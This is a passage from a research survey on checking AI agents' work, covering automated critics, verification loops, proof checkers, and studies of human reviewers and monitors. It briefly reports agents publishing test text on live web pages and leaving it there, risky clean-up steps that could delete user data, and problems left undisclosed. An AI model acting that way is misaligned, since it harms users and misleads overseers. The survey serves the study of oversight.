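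Reminders are useful because agents rarely test what they have just changed. On Terminal-Bench, unaided agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again or stopping. After the most effective kind of reminder, agents ran a check within two turns in 58% to 72% of cases. They also wrote less text overall, which explains why some reminders lowered the cost.

A gate that rejects the work creates a lot of extra work because its message doesn't identify a problem. Agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a rejection, compared with 4 to 6 when a gate asked them to inspect their changes. They also changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs with a rejection, which is risky if the work was already right. When a gate asked Kimi-K2.7-Code to test a web server again, the agent published test text on the live pages and left it there. That run failed, although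 the same model had passed without the gate.

The best gate rejected the work early enough to leave time for repairs. It raised the SWE-bench score by 6.2 points, almost as much as the best critic, which raised it by 6.6. But the gate increased the cost by about half, while critics increased it by at most 4%.

In one Terminal-Bench task, a critic caught an error that the agent's own tests had missed. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the task finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern didn't find the date. The agent fixed the pattern and passed. In a run without a critic, the same model's last 39 tests all succeeded, but the pattern failed the official test. The agent had apparently assumed in both its pattern and its tests that the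 address comes first.

Self-checking can find such a fault too. In another run, a gate rejected MiniMax-M2.5's pattern, and the agent discovered the problem after 26 more tests had shown nothing wrong. A critic's finding is useless if the agent has no time left to act on it. On one task, the critic correctly reported that GLM-5.2's program did not clean up after a cancelled job, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent could finish the repair.

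### What the critic should see

The researchers gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and gave others the whole trace as well. They also varied whether critics based their checks on the task's requirements alone or also on the agent's assumptions and claims.

| Critic sees | Checks based on | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task and agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
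| Changes | Task alone | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes and trace | Task and agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Changes and trace | Task alone | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The trace helped on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. A third test used 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or an interactive 3D lamp. Human raters compared each design's results with the unaided agent's, without knowing which design had produced which. Critics that saw only the changes had a net preference (the share of wins minus the share of losses) of 21.2 points, compared with 13.2 for critics that also saw the trace. When the critics had to look at the rendered result, these figures rose to 23.8 and 21.6. The raters slightly preferred the unaided agent's work to that of agents given initial instructions or reminders.

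The researchers recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. This suits programs, which the critic can run. For a factual report, the critic probably also needs the part of the trace that shows which pages the agent opened. The comparison did not include a critic that saw the searches and pages but not the agent's argument.

### More rounds or more critics

A team with money for more review can repeat it after each revision, or have several critics inspect the same work and combine their findings before the agent revises it. The researchers tried both approaches on Terminal-Bench.

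| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics and four rounds cost about the same in critic fees, $0.14 per run. The rounds cost more overall because the agent, usually the more expensive model, had to resume work after each one. Most of the gain came from the first added critic or round. The effect of a second round also varied by model. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

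### How far the comparison applies

With about 30 tasks and three runs of each, the result of a single run changes a model's score by more than a percentage point. If all runs were independent, the average gain across the seven models would have a standard error of nearly 3 points on Terminal-Bench and about 2.5 on SWE-bench. The critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are therefore probably real, but the differences between the four critic designs could easily be due to chance. The critic with the smallest gain, 5.9 points, had a higher baseline than the others (56.8%). With that critic, the models solved 62.7% of tasks, slightly more than the 62.0% they solved with the design that gained 6.9 points.

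Results differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from critics on SWE-bench. Without that model, the average gain from critics on SWE-bench would be about 2 to 5 points. GLM-5.2 gained 9.2 to 13.8 points from rejection gates on SWE-bench, but its results with critics ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7. A team should therefore test a design on the model it uses before relying on the average.

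Every critic was Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less than a quarter as much per unit of output as the two Qwen models it reviewed. The low added cost depends on using this cheaper critic. The critic also differed from the agent in model, context and evidence at once, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three kinds of independence.

The benchmarks also limit what these results show. The researchers chose some tasks because unaided agents had room to improve on them, so gains over a full benchmark would probably be smaller. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because some of its tests rejected correct solutions, so some good repairs may have earned no credit. Most importantly, a critic can check a program by running it, but to check the Northmere report it would have to open the filing, and the tests of search agents suggest that models do this kind of work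 less reliably.

### Observing the result by a different route

Dastidar describes a four-step loop in a commercial AI business analyst. The agent executes an action. The system then observes the result through different software from the one that produced it, compares it with the request, and has the agent correct any discrepancy before observing again.

Claude Opus 4.6 edits spreadsheets with a Python library that writes formulas but doesn't calculate them, so the model doesn't receive their results. LibreOffice then recalculates the sheet, a separate routine reads the values back, and a small trained model compares them with the request. If the small model flags a problem, Claude makes a correction and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

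The different route matters because an agent can't find some errors by rereading its work. If Claude reread its formula, it would see the same text that had looked right a moment earlier. The recalculated value gives it new information, as the filing would for someone who had read only the Northmere draft.

Dastidar's reliability model gives the chance that a step is right after the loop has checked it:

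p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here *p* is the chance that the step was right at first, *c* is the share of errors the check catches, and *r* is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. The check flags a correct step with probability *f*, and the resulting "correction" damages that step with probability *b*. The first part of the sum covers correct steps that stay correct, and the second covers errors that the loop repairs.

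The main test had 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the loop ran on 397 of them. Of those 397 spreadsheets, 40 contained errors. The check flagged 8 of the 40, and the agent repaired 6 of those 8. The check raised no false alarms on the other 357. This gives a catch rate of 20%, a repair rate of 75% and an escape probability of 80%. The table below uses these figures in the formula for a ten-step task in which each step is right 95% of the time. It is only an illustration, because Dastidar measured the rates on whole spreadsheets rather than single steps.

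| Loop | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% |
| Measured rates | 95.8% | 65% |
| Same, but catches 80% of errors | 98.0% | 82% |
| Measured rates, plus false alarms on 5% of correct steps, half of them damaging | 93.4% | 50% |

The last row shows why a reviewer that catches few errors must also raise very few false alarms. With these numbers, if half of all false alarms cause damage, the loop does harm once it flags more than about 1.6% of correct steps.

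The loop added only a little to the product's overall score. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.25% on a public leaderboard with a minimal prompt. Better prompts and software around the model raised this to 89.75%, and the loop raised it to 91.25%. Dastidar treats differences below about 3 points as unresolved, so the scores alone would not establish the loop's 1.5-point gain. The six repairs in the run's records are firmer evidence, although they come from one run by the firm that sells the product.

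If the check had caught the 32 errors it missed and the agent had repaired them at the same 75% rate, another 24 tasks would have succeeded, or 6% of the total. Nobody has yet established how many of these errors were visible in the recalculated values. It is also uncertain how much of the loop's benefit came from the observer's independence. Repairs dropped when Claude checked its own work, but Dastidar did not test a second large model that had not written the spreadsheets.

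### Cheap checks before costly ones

Since deterministic checks take so little compute, it makes sense to run them first and use a model judge only on work that passes. Afoud and Wu built their pilot this way. Seven code checks tested each answer for problems such as being empty, being the wrong type of thing or coming from a tool error. In one version, a model judge then assessed whether the evidence supported the answers that passed.

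The code checks led to eight corrections from 24 rejections and the judge led to one from three, so both averaged one correction per three rejections. The judge's one correction came from catching an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line code check for this fault. They suggest using a model judge while building a pipeline and writing a code check for each fault it keeps finding.

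The pilot's main result is less informative than it looks. The agent with code checks and no planner answered eight of ten questions, while the agents without checks answered none. But the ten were five questions asked twice, and the second attempts repeated the first exactly, so the real score was four out of five. The checked agents also had a rule against repeating the same tool call, which might account for most of the difference, since many of the unchecked agents failed by repeating calls endlessly.

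Code checks are predictably weak at catching wrong results that look valid individually. In one case, an agent had to find the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England, and it planned four searches. The second search returned the wrong navigator. The third was supposed to use a region but used that navigator's name instead, and it returned James Cook. Every check passed because each result was a real name of the right type from a retrieved page. A check on whether the steps fit together could have caught that the third search had received a person's name instead of a place.

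The balance between code checks and judges also depends on the model. The pilot's small model, Llama 3.1 8B, often produced malformed output. In exploratory runs with larger models, the agents finished more often but sometimes gave fluent answers that their evidence did not support. The judge rejected some of these answers, but no code check rejected any. Stronger agents may therefore leave fewer errors for simple code checks to find and more for a judge or a person.

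### One agent proposes errors, another confirms them

Model judges tend to be unreliable when they assess a long piece of work as a whole. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that checks mathematical proofs before a human expert reads them and splits the job between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in progressively smaller parts. The validator receives the proof with one proposed error at a time and decides whether that error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.

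Confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one. On research-level problems, Nie and colleagues had the same model judge whole proofs and proposed errors, and measured how well it ranked bad cases above good ones. It scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on proposed errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. OSVerify rejects a proof if the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a threshold for at least one error. The threshold is set so that the system rejects few valid proofs, because losing a rare correct result is worse than reading another bad one. The comparison method, voting, asks the model 16 times whether the whole proof is right and counts the rejections. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of valid ones.

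| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof, research level | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. More votes would not have closed the gap, because their benefit levelled off. On the research-level problems, OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same amount of computation.

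The number of proofs an expert reads for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − v)(1 − R) / (v(1 − F)),

where *v* is the share of proofs that are valid, *R* is the share of invalid proofs the system rejects and *F* is the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejects. Suppose one proof in ten is valid. An expert with no filter reads ten proofs for each valid one. With the Putnam results and *F* at 5%, voting reduces this to about 6.8 and OSVerify to about 3.8. The same formula would apply to an analyst with a queue of agent reports, if somebody could estimate the three rates.

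These rates would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because Nie and colleagues set each threshold using valid proofs from the same test set, whereas a working system would have to set it in advance using other proofs. They chose fairly weak models (gpt-oss-120b for the figures above) to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer.

With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number-theory paper in which twelve rounds of review by other AI systems, including one based on GPT-6 Astra, had found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and these are selected successes, so they do not show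 how often it misses errors or raises false alarms on published work.

### Claims, executed checks and unresolved points

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer that records its checks, so a person can see what it examined, which a score or a vote doesn't show. One model turns the agent's run into a list of claims, such as "the file contains the fifth-ranked document". Another derives the requirements from the original task without seeing the agent's answer, so the agent cannot quietly replace the goal with an easier one. A third looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.

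For each requirement, separate models then propose a check, run it and review the result. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every requirement passed a conclusive check |
| Supported | Every requirement passed, but some checks were not conclusive |
| Partial | Every check that could run passed, but some could not run |
| Unverified | A check failed to complete, or the only evidence was the agent's own record |
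| Refuted | A conclusive check showed that an essential requirement was not met |

Sun and colleagues first used the system to choose the best of five finished runs on Terminal-Bench. On the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed, it succeeded on 30. A reviewer that used the same model to give scores succeeded on 24, and the best published version of that reviewer succeeded on about 28. The comparison may favour the new system, because Sun and colleagues gave credit when any of the runs tied for first place was correct, and a system with five verdicts will produce more ties than one with finely graded scores.

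They also had the system check claims while an agent was working. The agent solved more tasks on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software security) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Each task was run only once per condition, and the result on any one benchmark could be chance. Across all three benchmarks, the agent with the verifier solved 30 tasks that the unaided agent failed and failed 9 that the unaided agent solved, a difference unlikely to be chance. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the unaided agent the same extra computation, so some of the gain may come from that computation rather than the method of review.

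In one case the verifier was stricter than the benchmark. A task asked for a fast program to solve a matrix problem, and the benchmark gave an agent's program full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a small matrix for which the program's answer did not satisfy the condition stated in the task. It saved that matrix, so anyone can reproduce the failure.

The verifier's failures often came from weak evidence. On one task it approved a wrong answer because it had checked the agent's ranking of documents against the ranking the agent had computed. In the Northmere case, this would be like confirming $389 million by looking it up in the agent's notes. Using a stronger model in every role fixed the ranking error, but both the original and stronger models approved a damaged database after comparing it with the agent's own repaired copy. Both also rejected a correct program because it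 used a standard component that the task had not listed. Clear instructions about which sources have authority would probably help more here than a better model.

### When the reviewer and the maker disagree

All of these designs need a rule for disagreement, and they differ in who has the last word.

| Design | Effect of an objection | If the disagreement continues |
|---|---|---|
| Critic in the 17-design comparison | The agent receives the findings and revises its work | With one round of review, nobody checks the revision |
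| Dastidar's loop | The agent makes a correction and the small model checks it | The loop ends after two rounds |
| Afoud and Wu's pipeline | A controller blocks the output and orders a new attempt | The system declines to answer and names the stage that failed |
| OSVerify | The system rejects the proof only if the validator confirms a serious error | A proof with no confirmed error goes to a human expert |
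| Agent-as-a-Verifier | The agent receives the refutation and any counterexample | On two of the three benchmarks, the system returns an agent without a certificate to work up to three times |

The best rule depends on which mistake would do more harm. OSVerify lets doubtful work through because a person will read it anyway. Before an agent overwrites an approved report or sends a payment, it is safer to block the action until somebody resolves the objection.

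A binding objection also needs a limit, because the reviewer can be wrong. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a model judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, usually because the plan could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan could do. After a fixed number of attempts, the controller dropped the plan and had the agent answer directly.

Disagreement is easiest to settle when the objection includes a test that the maker can repeat. In the 17-design comparison, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote an old COBOL program in Python, and the tests it ran found no difference between the two versions. The critic then tried a purchase that cost more than the customer's balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the original left out, which made the record one character too long. Before changing anything, the agent ran the critic's case on the old program and confirmed the difference. In a factual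 report, the nearest equivalent to such a test is a link to the exact row of the filing.

Some objections cannot be settled this way and should go to a person. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical statements into a language a computer can check. When a statement fails verification, an agent repairs simple faults, such as a wrong sign or a missing premise, and runs the checks again. Harder cases go to human review. Work cannot move to the next stage until every equation has either passed or been entered in the human-review file. A separate log of corrected statements shows the team which mistakes its agents make.

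## Experiments with human reviewers

Sending a hard case to a person helps only if the person notices what is wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues measured how long 48 people took to supervise an agent under different schedules. Other experiments from 2026 measured how many of an agent's mistakes people catch and how sure they feel afterwards.

### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. As it works, it displays its plan, screenshots and a description of each action.

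In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and ask for changes. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

| Task | Wrong results | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart contained two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
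| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find |

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they include errors that people noticed but could not correct. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

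Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers using each type of summary and could always open the full trace.

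| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The 39% and 65% figures represent 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, a difference of six. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. The result was a reason to develop the specification further, but did not establish that the specification works better.

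For the last study, the researchers built the specification into Magentic-UI's interface. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking on it opened the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g |
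|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives a g of about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

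A study of twelve people can show how reviewers go wrong, but it can only roughly estimate how often. The 95% interval for the new interface's effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might have made judgments moderately worse or much better. The interval for the time to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for confidence in wrong answers starts at 0.01, so it barely excludes zero.

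The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the old and new interfaces, an escape probability of about 46%. The gain of four percentage points in overall accuracy came entirely from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old interface and none with the new.

Confidence also became a less reliable sign that an accepted answer was right. With the old interface, people's confidence averaged 3.64 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, the two averages were almost equal, at 4.82 and 4.71. Sending only hesitant approvals to a second reviewer would have caught some errors with the old interface and probably few with the new one. However, each average for wrong answers comes from only 11 judgments.

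### When the process looks reasonable

Six of the 12 people who tried the three summaries said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Others cited the evidence shown, such as a screenshot for every criterion they could think of. In the last study, participants often checked parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

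An agent can carry out a good plan badly, so a good plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The Northmere agent opened the official filing, copied a figure, looked for a second source and updated its draft. A flowchart of those steps would look like careful work, but the mistake is visible only in the reporting period on the second page.

Reviewers should probably start with the claim and the conditions it must meet, then see the exact passage that bears on each condition, with the surrounding steps one click away. The full trace alone is not enough. Participants who compared the summaries ranked it the best of the four displays for checking an answer, but also liked it least, and participants in the opening study missed errors while it was in front of them. Reviewers still need access to it, since people with the specification summary complained that it lacked context and went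 back to the full trace more often than people with the other summaries.

The ticks need to be based on something other than the agent's own claims. In these studies, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if it had not. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks added to people's false confidence. For Northmere, a deterministic check could tick "figure is for 2025" only after matching the column heading in the filing.

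A trace also leaves out what the agent did not do. Participants wanted to know what it had looked for without success and which other sources it could have used. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A list of the agent's assumptions would have shown this one to every participant.

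### Letting reviewers work with the evidence

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that reopens live versions of the web pages an agent used, so reviewers can change a filter and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a screenshot. A language model reads the record of the finished task and selects the pages the answer depends on. The tool then repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters so that each page appears roughly as the agent saw it, and highlights the relevant passages in red.

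In one example, a user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent has searched in Highland Park. The reviewer sees the wrong place name in red and corrects it on the page. The student filter and price sorting stay in place, so the reviewer gets the right listings without starting over.

The selection matters because most of a trace is irrelevant to the answer. In 96 recorded tasks, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages, and two annotators judged that only 2.2 of them were needed to check the result.

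Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary interface that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces included the step-by-step record. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just notice an error.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the submitted answer was right | 168 s | 130 s |
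| Right submissions, all trials | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right submissions when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Right submissions when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time savings and the rise in confidence are well beyond chance, but the difference in accuracy is not. When the agent was wrong, participants reached the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. The other nine HANSEL trials may include some in which participants tried to correct the answer and failed, as well as some in which they simply accepted it. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants accept the agent's answer after checking only that it had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

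The recordings suggest why reviewers were faster with HANSEL. In 10 of the 42 successful trials with the ordinary interface, participants began by opening a browser and doing the task themselves. Nobody began that way in the 46 successful trials with HANSEL. Participants started from the selected pages in 44 of those trials, and in half they finished without leaving the tool. But the reviewer then depends on the tool's selection. HANSEL missed about 14% of the pages that annotators considered necessary, and if the agent's mistake is on a missing page, the reviewer may find nothing wrong in the evidence shown.

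Both the Microsoft team and Zhang and colleagues found faster checking and greater confidence without a clear gain in accuracy. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than they did in these experiments. In both controlled comparisons, half of the answers were wrong, and participants knew they had to judge them. An analyst who meets one wrong report in fifty has less reason to keep looking. Several of the Microsoft participants wanted lighter checking because they would not make the same effort in everyday life.

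### Choosing which decisions a person sees

A person can inspect a web task with five pages, but a long coding session may contain hundreds of actions, so a system has to choose which ones to show the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench to test whether language models can make that choice. The benchmark has three parts with 100 cases each.

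Two parts use software projects that the researchers altered. In one, they deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the model has to find code behaviour that the documentation no longer specifies. In the other, they made five changes to each program, none of which its existing tests detected, and the model has to locate and explain the changes.

The remaining part, FeedbackTrace, comes from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model reads the session up to just before the objection, then must name the one decision the user most needs to confirm and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In an illustrative case, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting data the user wanted to keep.

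The researchers also built an evidence graph to make long records easier to read. Ordinary code, with no model calls, groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, and links every item to its place in the original record. For Northmere, the analyst's request, the two pages and the message announcing a new figure would appear together, even if a hundred other steps separated them in the record.

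With the graph, seven of eight models scored between 0.48 and 0.52 at naming the decision, and the eighth scored 0.28. Without it, the same seven scored between 0.38 and 0.51, and the eighth scored 0.26. Two other language models judged the answers. They gave 1 to an answer with the same meaning as the reference, 0.5 to one that captured the same decision or a necessary part of it but left something out, and 0 to any other. Each model's score is the average over all sessions and both judges.

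A model could therefore get a score of one half by finding half of the decisions exactly and missing the rest, or by describing every decision incompletely. The difference matters in practice because an incomplete description can still lead a reviewer to the right place. The score also doesn't measure false alarms, since every session contained a decision worth checking and the models' instructions included this fact.

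Several features of the test make the exact values uncertain. All the models ran with extended reasoning turned off or set to low, so they might do better with more computation. The two judges' scores for a model differed by about 0.1 on average, which is as large as the biggest improvement from the graph. Users' objections define the right answers, so the test cannot include a harmful decision that no user noticed.

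Long sessions were harder. Sun and colleagues compared the shortest third of the sessions with the longest third for three of the models. Without the graph, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The graph raised the share for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

The study included no test of whether the flagged decisions help people catch more errors. In five research tasks, a coding agent given the graph disclosed problems that it had not disclosed without it, such as validation data that had leaked into training, but these were selected cases. At this level of accuracy, a team could use such a monitor to decide what a reviewer reads first, but letting it exclude items from review would be risky, especially when an action cannot be undone.

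### Repeated approvals

Each of these experiments lasted about an hour, but an analyst may approve agents' work every day for months. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this experience makes people worse at reviewing. Frequent requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and automation bias adds to the problem. Because the agent now does the underlying work, reviewers also lose practice in the skills they need to recognise its mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this last problem an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

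Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans. Users would then review the agent's work even less carefully.

The feedback loop in this argument is a hypothesis, and the other parts have different degrees of support. Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, and in the Microsoft studies people were willing to accept a wrong answer after a glance at a plausible process. Evidence that agents erode skills is newer and comes largely from users' own reports and from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a language model.

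One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers' performance declines or whether practice can offset the decline.

Their most measurable proposals concern signs of reviewer fatigue. A team could record whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers spend no more time on complex work than on simple work, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has an innocent explanation. Reviews may get shorter because the reviewer is more skilled, and disagreements may become rarer because the agent has improved.

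Planted errors can distinguish between these explanations. If a reviewer misses more of them than before, the reviewer is probably paying less attention, whether or not the agent has changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

A useful estimate of the escape probability requires many planted errors. A reviewer who misses 5 of 20 has an observed rate of 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%. With 25 misses out of 100, it narrows to about 17% to 35%. A small team could detect a collapse in attention within weeks but would need much longer to notice a gradual decline. The team must also remove every planted error before the work leaves the review queue. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to improve their scores instead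 of their judgment.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

People are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, a tendency called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's output. A milder version lets reviewers decide whether and when to see it. They also suggest asking reviewers short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change their minds.

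These ideas come from earlier research on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs can reduce overreliance by forcing people to think before accepting a recommendation. Users may like such designs less, which gives a company a reason to leave them out. Advice on a single decision is simpler to review than an agent's trace, so the benefit may not be the same size for agents.

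Mitchell and colleagues' paper contains no experiment and ends with a call for others to test the proposed methods. Neither the new Microsoft interface nor HANSEL had reviewers commit to an answer first, although both research teams suggest studying such methods as a remedy for false confidence. The HANSEL participants who redid a task in their own browser chose to do something similar. Their success doesn't show that the method works, because the analysis of starting points covered only trials that ended correctly.

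The drawback is that the reviewer has to do part of the agent's job. An analyst who must find Northmere's cost of sales before seeing the agent's figure gains little from the agent. It would take less work for the analyst to write down only which year and which row of the income statement the report needs, before the two figures appear. A 2024 figure would then conflict with what the analyst had written. This question could be reserved for consequential steps, such as overwriting an approved number, because reviewers who were asked it at every step would soon answer without thinking.

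### One reviewer or two

Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a second person for consequential actions. How much this helps depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same errors and whether the second knows what the first decided.

For a rough calculation, suppose each reviewer misses 46% of wrong answers, the rate in the last Microsoft study, and either of them can block the work. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46). But some errors are hard for everybody. If each reviewer misses 12% of one half of the errors and 80% of the other half, each still misses 46% overall, but 33% of errors get past both.

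Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, also approves without checking the work in half of the cases, and reviews normally in the rest. The one-half rate is an assumption, because the Microsoft team did not measure it.

| Arrangement | Errors missed if all are equally hard | Errors missed if half are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 46% | 46% |
| Two separate reviewers | 21% | 33% |
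| Second reviewer sees the approval | 34% | 39% |

In the more realistic right-hand column, a separate second reviewer lowers the share of missed errors by 13 percentage points. A second reviewer who sees the first verdict lowers it by about 7, though that review may cost nearly as much. Two reviewers also reject more good work. With the old Microsoft interface, people rejected 2 of 24 right answers, or about 8%. If two separate reviewers each rejected correct reports at that rate and either could block a report, about 16% of correct reports would be sent back.

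Researchers often use separate review when they label data. The second reviewer of FeedbackTrace saw none of the first reviewer's labels or notes, and the two agreed on 93 of 100 sessions. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because both can overlook the same thing. They can also agree by chance. Two annotators agreed on 91% of the passages that HANSEL had highlighted, but most of the passages were valid, so they would have agreed on roughly three quarters by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

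The reasons for hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second apply mainly to approvals. An approval gives the second reviewer no specific claim to check and a reason to be less careful. A specific objection, such as "this figure is from the 2024 column", is worth sharing because confirming a named error is easier than finding an unknown one. Results from the proof-checking system OSVerify showed this for language models. A team could therefore have both people review separately, hide approvals until both have finished, and then pass any objection to the other reviewer with the evidence for it.

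As with automatic reviewers, the second person adds more by working from separate evidence, such as Northmere's filing instead of the agent's summary.

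## Observations and cases from systems in use

The people in these experiments knew that somebody would assess their work, and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Neither is usually true in ordinary use. Records from working systems cover far more decisions than an experiment can, made by people who live with the consequences. But these records often lack a comparison group, because companies tend to change their tools and tasks around the same time as their review process. They also contain no count of missed errors. If the analyst approves the Northmere report with $389 million in it and nobody reopens the filing, the records will show only an approved report.

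Field data can therefore show where, how often and how thoroughly people review, but seldom whether their review works.

### How developers supervise coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, so the findings concern much weaker agents than those of late 2026. Twelve of the developers used coding agents daily. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants.

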